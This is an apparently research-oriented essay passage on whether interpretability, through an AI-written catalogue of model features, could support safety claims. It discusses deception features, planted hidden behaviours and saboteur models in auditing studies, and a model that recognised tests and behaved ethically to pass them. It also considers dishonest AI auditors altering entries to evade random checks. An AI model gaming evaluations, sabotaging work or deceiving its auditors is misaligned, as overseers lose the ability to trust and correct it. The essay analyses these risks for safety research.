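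Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) made the map far more informative by using knowledge of what one part of the fly's brain is for, which is detecting motion. They took the wiring of that part and adjusted the unknown strengths of the connections until a model with that wiring could detect motion in videos. The activity of the model's neurons then agreed with recordings from many earlier experiments.

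Unlike the worm's biologists, researchers who study artificial networks know the exact strength of every connection and don't have to account for chemicals drifting between neurons. But they often don't know what a part is for, and the microprocessor experiment showed that a complete wiring diagram and perfect recordings may not reveal it.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Useful facts can also sit in the same library for years without anyone connecting them, as the information scientist Don Swanson found in 1986. One set of medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thicker blood and stickier platelets. Another set reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. Together they suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but the two sets rarely cited each other, and Swanson could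 find nobody who had made the connection.

Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues later tested his hypothesis in a controlled trial, published in 1989, that gave fish oil or a placebo to 32 patients. The fish oil helped those who had Raynaud's on its own, but not those who had it because of another disease.

AI copies ought to be good at this kind of search. Swanson connected fish oil to Raynaud's through blood. The catalogue would record its connections explicitly, so a copy could look for every case in which one feature affects a second and the second affects a third. But if each of 34 million features affects 100 others, there are 340 billion of these two-step chains, and most will be of no interest. Swanson knew that a treatment for Raynaud's would be worth having, and the copies would need a similar idea of what they were looking for.

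The method also relies on a middle term, such as the state of the blood, which was linked to both fish oil and Raynaud's. Two features that do something strange only when both are active may have no such link in their entries, in which case a search for chains wouldn't find them.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

Mathematicians now have a large body of written results that no person has put together. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them written by an AI model it hadn't made public. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, though four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched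 the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a plus or minus sign wrong, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's statement that its own audit found the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some without a Lean proof will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

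Reading has been slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought seven of them relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. AI mistakes can also be hard to spot. After an earlier test of AI on research problems, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that nobody who understood the words would have made some of the AI's mistakes.

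Bañuelos (2026) reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof found by another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. They were about to publish when OpenAI released its own proof of the same conjecture. As a rough estimate, if every problem in the release took two people ten working days, all 372 would take about 7,400 person-days, or three and a half months for 100 mathematicians. That is possible, but the right specialists are scarce, and many may not want to spend their time this way. Peter Woit complains in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians really want new understanding, and that solved problems were only ever a stand-in for it.

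By the end of November, nobody seemed to have published a count of the manuscripts that outside mathematicians had checked or understood. The release is probably the closest thing so far to a catalogue made by AI copies. Its results are recorded and searchable, and a computer has checked a large share of them, but people have absorbed only a little.

### Why a description can't be settled like a theorem

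For theorems, though, people can at least settle what is true. In the 1990s, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved that nobody can stack equal spheres more tightly than greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees worked on the proof for four years and were still only 99 per cent sure of it. Hales then organised a complete check by computer, which took until 2014.

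That kind of check can now take a day. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, and it came to 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said he was publishing before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof, on the basis of four checks:

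1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Lean's main library, and experts had examined it.
2. The code runs without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one.
4. Every step is valid, according to several separate checking programs.

The fourth check is the only one people can't do themselves. The core of Lean is a small program called the kernel, which compares each step with a short list of logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written kernels in several different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Checking a proof with several kernels is much better than having AI copies vote, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

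Lean could not check a catalogue entry such as "active on informal French" until someone had defined informal French exactly, including slang, misspellings and English sentences with a French phrase in them. Two researchers would write different definitions, and no program could determine which was correct. Mathematicians also have to agree on a statement before Lean can check a proof of it, but they do this once for each theorem, and the definition behind the Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line. A catalogue would need 34 million such agreed definitions.

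Some entries are easy to state exactly, such as "active if and only if the current token is 'because'". But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can try them all. A proof would have to work from the weights, and researchers have so far managed compact proofs only for very small networks. The exact claim is also likely to be false. If the feature responds to "because" 999 times in 1,000 and once to "since", the entry is still very useful, but it's false as a theorem. Researchers could instead make the weaker claim that the entry holds for 99 per cent of a particular collection of texts. A computer can check that by counting, but the result doesn't cover any other text.

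Even a proof of when a feature is active wouldn't establish what the feature does for the network, as the features for risky actions showed. Mathematicians recently met a mild version of this problem. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids, came with both a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. Checking the code therefore gave readers no assurance about the paper's explanation, and a catalogue's entries are explanations.

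Checking a proof can bring people closer to an explanation. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had doubts about one of his own proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that put it into Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Lean displayed exactly what remained to be shown at each stage, so they could work on one small piece and be certain that it would fit.

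AI copies cataloguing a network have nothing as reliable to guide them, except perhaps for small circuits. Olah has argued that if a circuit is small enough, questions about its behaviour become questions of mathematics, and that with enough effort people might be able to break claims about a whole model into claims about its circuits. A program could then check those smaller claims, but people would still have to agree that together they amounted to the original claim.

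## Whether the catalogue could support a safety claim

The claim people most want to break down this way is that a model will never do something dangerous, such as deliberately deceive its users. Testing can't establish this, because a model that behaved well on every input testers tried might still behave badly on one they missed. As Olah pointed out in 2023, machine learning usually deals in averages, but this claim is about the worst case.

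Elhage and colleagues had suggested a way round this in 2022. Every input has to act through the same features and circuits, so someone who had checked all of them would in a sense have covered every input, including ones nobody had thought of. Written out as an argument, enumerative safety has five premises:

1. The catalogue contains every feature and circuit that matters.
2. Its entries are correct.
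3. People can define the forbidden behaviour in terms of entries.
4. The checkers have compared every entry with that definition and found no match.
5. The checkers are trustworthy.

If all five are true, the model doesn't have the behaviour. Nobody has come close to doing this, and Olah called his sketch of it vague and highly speculative.

### Missing and misleading entries

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 per cent of the variation in one layer's activity unexplained, so no existing catalogue meets the first premise. A much better one could still fail. Say that 100 entries are relevant to a behaviour, and that the cataloguers find each of them with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that they find all 100 is

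0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 99 per cent chance of finding all 100, they would have to find each one with probability 0.9999.

How much this matters depends on how the entries produce the behaviour. If all 100 have to work together, finding most of them is enough to reveal the problem. But if the model has 100 separate triggers for writing faulty code, one missing entry is enough to make the safety claim false. The misses may also be related, because whatever hides one trigger from an autoencoder could hide similar ones. The chance of finding every trigger would then be higher than 37 per cent, but if any were missed, many probably would be.

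Random checks might not reveal one problem with the second premise. When researchers suppress one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its function, which is known as self-repair. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists this among the reasons why complete reverse engineering still seems far off. For example, a model might have a feature that helps it deceive people and a backup that does the same job whenever the first is inactive. An AI copy that suppresses the first feature sees no change and records that it has little effect. Another copy gets the same result with the backup. Both entries are misleading, even though the copies reported their tests accurately. Suppressing the two features together would reveal their effect, but the copies would have to know which of the 6 × 10¹⁴ pairs to try.

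A defender could reply that only a small part of the catalogue is relevant to any one danger, so the copies could test that part far more thoroughly than the rest. That would help a good deal if people could identify that part.

### What deception would look like in the catalogue

Elhage and colleagues suggest claiming that none of a model's deception features takes part in certain circuits. A catalogue could then contain thousands of deception features and still support a safety claim, provided that none of them influenced the circuits that determine what the model tells its users. The claim that a model has no deception features at all would be the easiest to check, but they note that it is the wrong one, because a model that represents the world has to represent the unpleasant things in it. A model with no concept of deception couldn't summarise *Othello* or warn someone about a fraudulent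 email.

Someone has to specify which circuits to rule out. One rule might forbid any circuit that makes the model assert a statement it represents as false. But this would also forbid writing a liar's dialogue in a play or making up the wrong answers for a quiz. An exception for fiction would allow false answers to a serious question that the model misclassified as a game. The rule would also miss a model that misled people by choosing which truths to mention. Olah thought it might be enough to rule out "deliberate" failures, but said it was very unclear how to capture that.

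The definition can be inexact as long as it flags too many entries rather than too few, since people can examine whatever it flags. If a broad definition flagged one entry in 1,000, there would be 34,000 to examine. At ten minutes each, that would take one person nearly three years, which a company could easily pay for.

But broad definitions don't help if no single entry looks suspicious. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of interpretability, raised this problem in a 2023 debate with the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, published as *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*. Segerie called enumerative safety poorly specified and thought deception might be so diffuse that no single part of the model was deceptive. Even a perfect label might not show whether a function was dangerous. A function that responds to the sight of a gun, for example, could serve either self-defence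 or attack. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Critiques of Interpretability* similarly says that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than individual features.

Bushnaq conceded much of this. He didn't expect to find a lying component either. He thought a model might have parts for predicting people and getting on with them, and use those parts to lie when lying suited its aims. He hoped researchers would learn to identify the aims themselves inside a network, but he said they had no idea yet what an aim looks like there. Segerie answered that a model might deceive people without any clear aim that matched the deception.

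An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how hard it can be to express even a simpler concept in catalogue entries. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. They compared features from sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a network's activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The training set had 4,046 prompts. A separate set of 3,850 included unfamiliar tricks for getting round a model's refusals and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

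The linear probe was nearly perfect on both the training prompts and the unfamiliar ones. No single feature was enough, even on the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features was enough there, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

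The researchers couldn't tell whether the network had a single concept of harmful intent that the autoencoders had missed or the probe was combining many different concepts. The catalogue would be incomplete in the first case, while in the second no definition in terms of a few entries could have worked.

### Trusting AI to audit AI

If AI copies write the entries, test them and search them for danger, a person's main reason to believe the safety claim is her trust in the copies. This was Olah's larger worry about automation. The copies could all make the same honest mistakes, but it would be worse if they were trying to hide something, particularly if the model being audited was the same as the auditor or closely related to it.

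Dishonest copies wouldn't have to falsify much. If they altered 100 entries out of 34 million, a random check of 3,000 entries would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them.

The company could give the work to an older, weaker model that it had more reason to trust. Bushnaq saw a dilemma in relying on AI to write new systems from scratch, because a model may be too weak to do the job or strong enough to evade the safeguards, and people may not be able to tell which. Segerie replied that reverse engineering with AI has the same problem. The problem is somewhat less serious for the catalogue, because a weak model may be able to fill in entries by a known method. But agents that did well on small circuits have done badly on a larger one, so the weak model may not be good enough for the entries that matter most.

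Olah feared that ways around the trust problem could make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods, in which case combining them would add little protection. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous model in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same models, one in ten does. Two checks that both depend on the same AI's honesty are likely to be closer to the second case.

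People can at least test the checkers on models with known problems. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor tested all five, and a human researcher used its results to identify each one correctly within two hours.

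On its own, the automated audit exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but those warnings got lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into averages and an overall report. A catalogue that AI copies summarise level by level could lose evidence in the same way, and it would cover far more material. The test was harder than usual because even the harmless versions behaved erratically. All three saboteurs would have stood out compared with a normal production model.

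### Whether the parts explain the whole

Checking every part would be of little use if the parts couldn't explain the dangerous behaviour. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make this case in the AI Frontiers essay that compares networks with the weather. They doubt that anyone can reduce a model with terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they argue, the model itself could probably be much smaller. Explanations that short tend to keep the main patterns and omit the unusual cases, where the danger often is.

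They also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, did one task. When the researchers changed the task's format slightly, the parts they had identified explained less of what the model did.

The argument about size is weaker against a catalogue that nobody has to read, because it can run to billions of words and keep all the unusual cases. But the claim that a model never deceives anyone still needs an argument connecting it to the 34 million entries. A short argument may lose the unusual cases again, and only a machine can check a very long one.

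Hendrycks and Hiscott favour a top-down approach called representation engineering. Researchers look for a pattern across many neurons that goes with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken the pattern without breaking it into parts. As evidence that single parts explain little, Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that models often behave much as before when researchers remove whole layers. That seems to show mainly that networks have spare capacity. Engineers can explain what each of an airliner's engines does, even though the plane can fly on one.

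*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford page, argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. This is a fair point about the network itself, but it is less reassuring about an AI agent, whose behaviour also depends on what it reads.

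Bushnaq gave a more fundamental reason for optimism. A network with more weights than training examples could memorise the examples, but it would then do badly on new ones. If it does well on new ones, what it has learned must have a shorter description than the list of its weights. He contrasted GPT-3 and its 175 billion parameters with a polynomial of the same size fitted to internet text, which would be useless on any new sentence.

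Bushnaq said the difference is that many settings of a network's weights produce exactly the same behaviour. In the formula y = a × b × x, for example, a = 2 and b = 3 give the same results as a = 1 and b = 6. Only the product of a and b matters, so the formula's two parameters act as one. He cited mathematical work suggesting that trained networks are similarly far simpler than their parameter counts imply. He accepted that some of what networks store is just facts, but thought researchers could separate those facts from the program that uses them.

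Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but added that people might still not be able to understand a short description. A commenter on the debate imagined a model's effective size falling from a trillion to 100 million, which would still be far too much for a person.

That is less of a problem for AI copies, which could in principle write 100 million entries. But Bushnaq's argument suggests only that some simpler description exists, not that it is made of the features sparse autoencoders find. He thought most researchers were looking at the wrong units, like someone examining a laptop's chip to find which transistor belonged to the web browser. If he's right, there may be a much better catalogue than the one researchers are building.

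### Finding some problems without finding all of them

One good entry can be enough to expose a problem, so interpretability can be useful long before anyone has a complete catalogue. But a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was thorough.

Researchers have measured this by planting flaws in models for others to find. In 2025, Amodei described an exercise in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

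Anthropic then gave the job to AI agents. According to a summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent with standard settings found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the figure rose to 42 per cent. Extra copies help with this kind of task because only one of them has to find the crucial clue. The paper also reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to success.

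A larger test in 2026 was less favourable to interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of nearly 12,000 audits. It could make up to ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any was right.

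Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded about 37 per cent of the time. The best tools raised this to above 50 per cent by using a second model to generate a wide variety of prompts, without looking inside the model under investigation. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier targets, though some individual results were striking. In one group of models, the ordinary investigator never discovered the opposition to AI regulation, while an investigator with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, discovered it 88 per cent of the time.

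Sparse autoencoders occasionally gave useful leads too. On 50 unremarkable prompts, the most active features in one model included several for AI governance and regulatory frameworks, which gave the investigator a topic to ask about. But tools that revealed good evidence on their own often failed to improve the investigator's results. The investigator would try a tool a few times and go back to chatting, follow false leads, or see the hidden behaviour and not recognise it as the answer. A catalogue could fail to help for the same reasons, even if it contained the right entry.

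These tests are probably easier in some ways than finding problems in practice. The researchers knew there was something to find, and they had added it through brief extra training. That makes it possible to look only at what changed, as *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) does by comparing a model with an earlier version. A company could use this method to catalogue the differences between two releases, which might be far less work than cataloguing either one, but it would miss any problem that both releases shared.

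Interpretability can also answer a specific question. When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to zero. Google DeepMind recounts that the model had become good at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Using a single pair of contrasting prompts, Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that went with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This showed them that the zero was misleading, even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete.

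Companies can also monitor a model's activity while people are using it. Smith and colleagues think that linear probes could already do this with little computation for many kinds of unsafe behaviour. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become a big convert to these "really boring" tools. But a probe learns from labelled examples, so people have to know what they are looking for. Detecting a danger nobody has named requires a method for telling when the model's activity is unusual in a way that matters.

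### Explanations that only machines would use

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, is trying to develop explanations of networks that computers can find and use, whether or not any person can follow them. If it succeeded, the catalogue could be useful even if nobody understood it.

The compact proofs described earlier have to assume the worst case for whatever an explanation leaves out. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed a less pessimistic assumption: treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For 100 errors, each either +1 or −1, a proof has to allow for a total of 100, but if the errors are unrelated, the total will typically be about 10, the square root of 100. Unlike a proof, this estimate can turn out to be wrong, and finding a connection between the errors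 is a reason to revise it.

The catalogue could help with dangers too rare to turn up in testing. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two features are strongly active together, and each is strongly active on one text in 100,000. If the features are independent, both will be strongly active on about one text in 10 billion. If the weights show that certain prompts would activate both, the estimate should be much higher, and the company learns this without encountering such a prompt. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs on small language models. A method that used statistics of the network's activity did better than random testing, but methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the output did better still.

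The center also hopes to detect when a model behaves as usual but for a new reason. One of its standard examples is an AI that guards a diamond and has learned to keep it visible on camera. Normally the diamond appears on the screen because it's in the room. If someone put a photograph of it in front of the lens, the picture would be the same, but the explanation for all the earlier cases wouldn't apply. A computer could detect the mismatch without any concept of a diamond or a photograph.

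Such an alarm would avoid the third premise, since nobody would have to define deception in terms of features. It might go off too often, because many harmless situations are also new. The methods are also at an early stage. In January 2026, the center's researchers released a collection of networks as a challenge for the field, described as "uninterpreted" although all of them had fewer than 1,500 parameters.

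Another approach is to train an AI assistant to do the understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) describes a two-part system. One part compresses a model's activations into a small set of concepts, and the other uses only those concepts to predict the model's behaviour and answer users' questions. Training rewards correct predictions, so the assistant has to learn whatever helps it predict. A user could ask it about a model instead of consulting a catalogue. But even if the assistant had proved accurate on ordinary text, she would still have to decide whether to trust its answers about something rare.

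### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers now disagree about whether complete understanding is worth aiming for. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Its results with sparse autoencoders had been disappointing, and other groups had similar experiences. For instance, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had looked promising. The DeepMind team also saw no sign that the network activity autoencoders leave unexplained was disappearing.

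The team now picks problems whose solutions it can measure, such as finding a planted goal, and tries the simplest methods first. It still uses sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for and describes ambitious work as one bet among several. Nanda is blunter about enumerative safety, saying in an interview quoted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give the "robust guarantees" some people want.

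Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared the pragmatic approach to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which gives no warning of when it will stop working. He also thinks the field has made progress. In 2022, researchers needed a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. In OpenAI's sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough to explain behaviour of similar complexity. The comparison is somewhat tilted towards the newer work, because OpenAI trained those models to be easy to interpret.

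One demanding test would be to replace a network's activations with the ones its descriptions predict, and check whether the network still works. If a catalogue passed, that would be good evidence for its second premise. But Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this to mean that the field has a clear way to measure progress, and suggests a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model, as a milestone.

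One reader asked in reply what full understanding could mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about the model, the model contains too much detail for anyone to achieve it. If she can look things up for each question, as the catalogue's user does, she still has to understand the whole network to be sure that no hidden structure elsewhere makes her answer wrong. If she settles for answers that are usually right, her approach hardly differs from the pragmatic one. AI copies could search for the hidden structure for her, but then she could rely on her answer only as far as she had reason to trust them.

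Another reader gave a better reason to keep the ambitious goal. A company that detects a warning sign inside its models will be tempted to train new models until the sign disappears, but this may only make the sign harder to detect. Checks based on a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. The two camps don't disagree much in practice, since even the first critic liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue.

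Whether the catalogue could support a safety claim may depend heavily on how much of the work AI can take over. In August 2026, automated researchers reportedly mitigated ten known failures. That is encouraging for repairs, but people already knew about all ten, and a safety claim depends on there being no other failures.

Anthropic's target lies between the two camps. In 2025, Amodei wrote that the company wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The published results fall well short of that. Interpretability tools weren't the best performers in AuditBench, and the auditor that used natural language autoencoders missed its model's hidden motive in most attempts. Even if Anthropic meets the target, a method that detects most problems can't show that a model has none.
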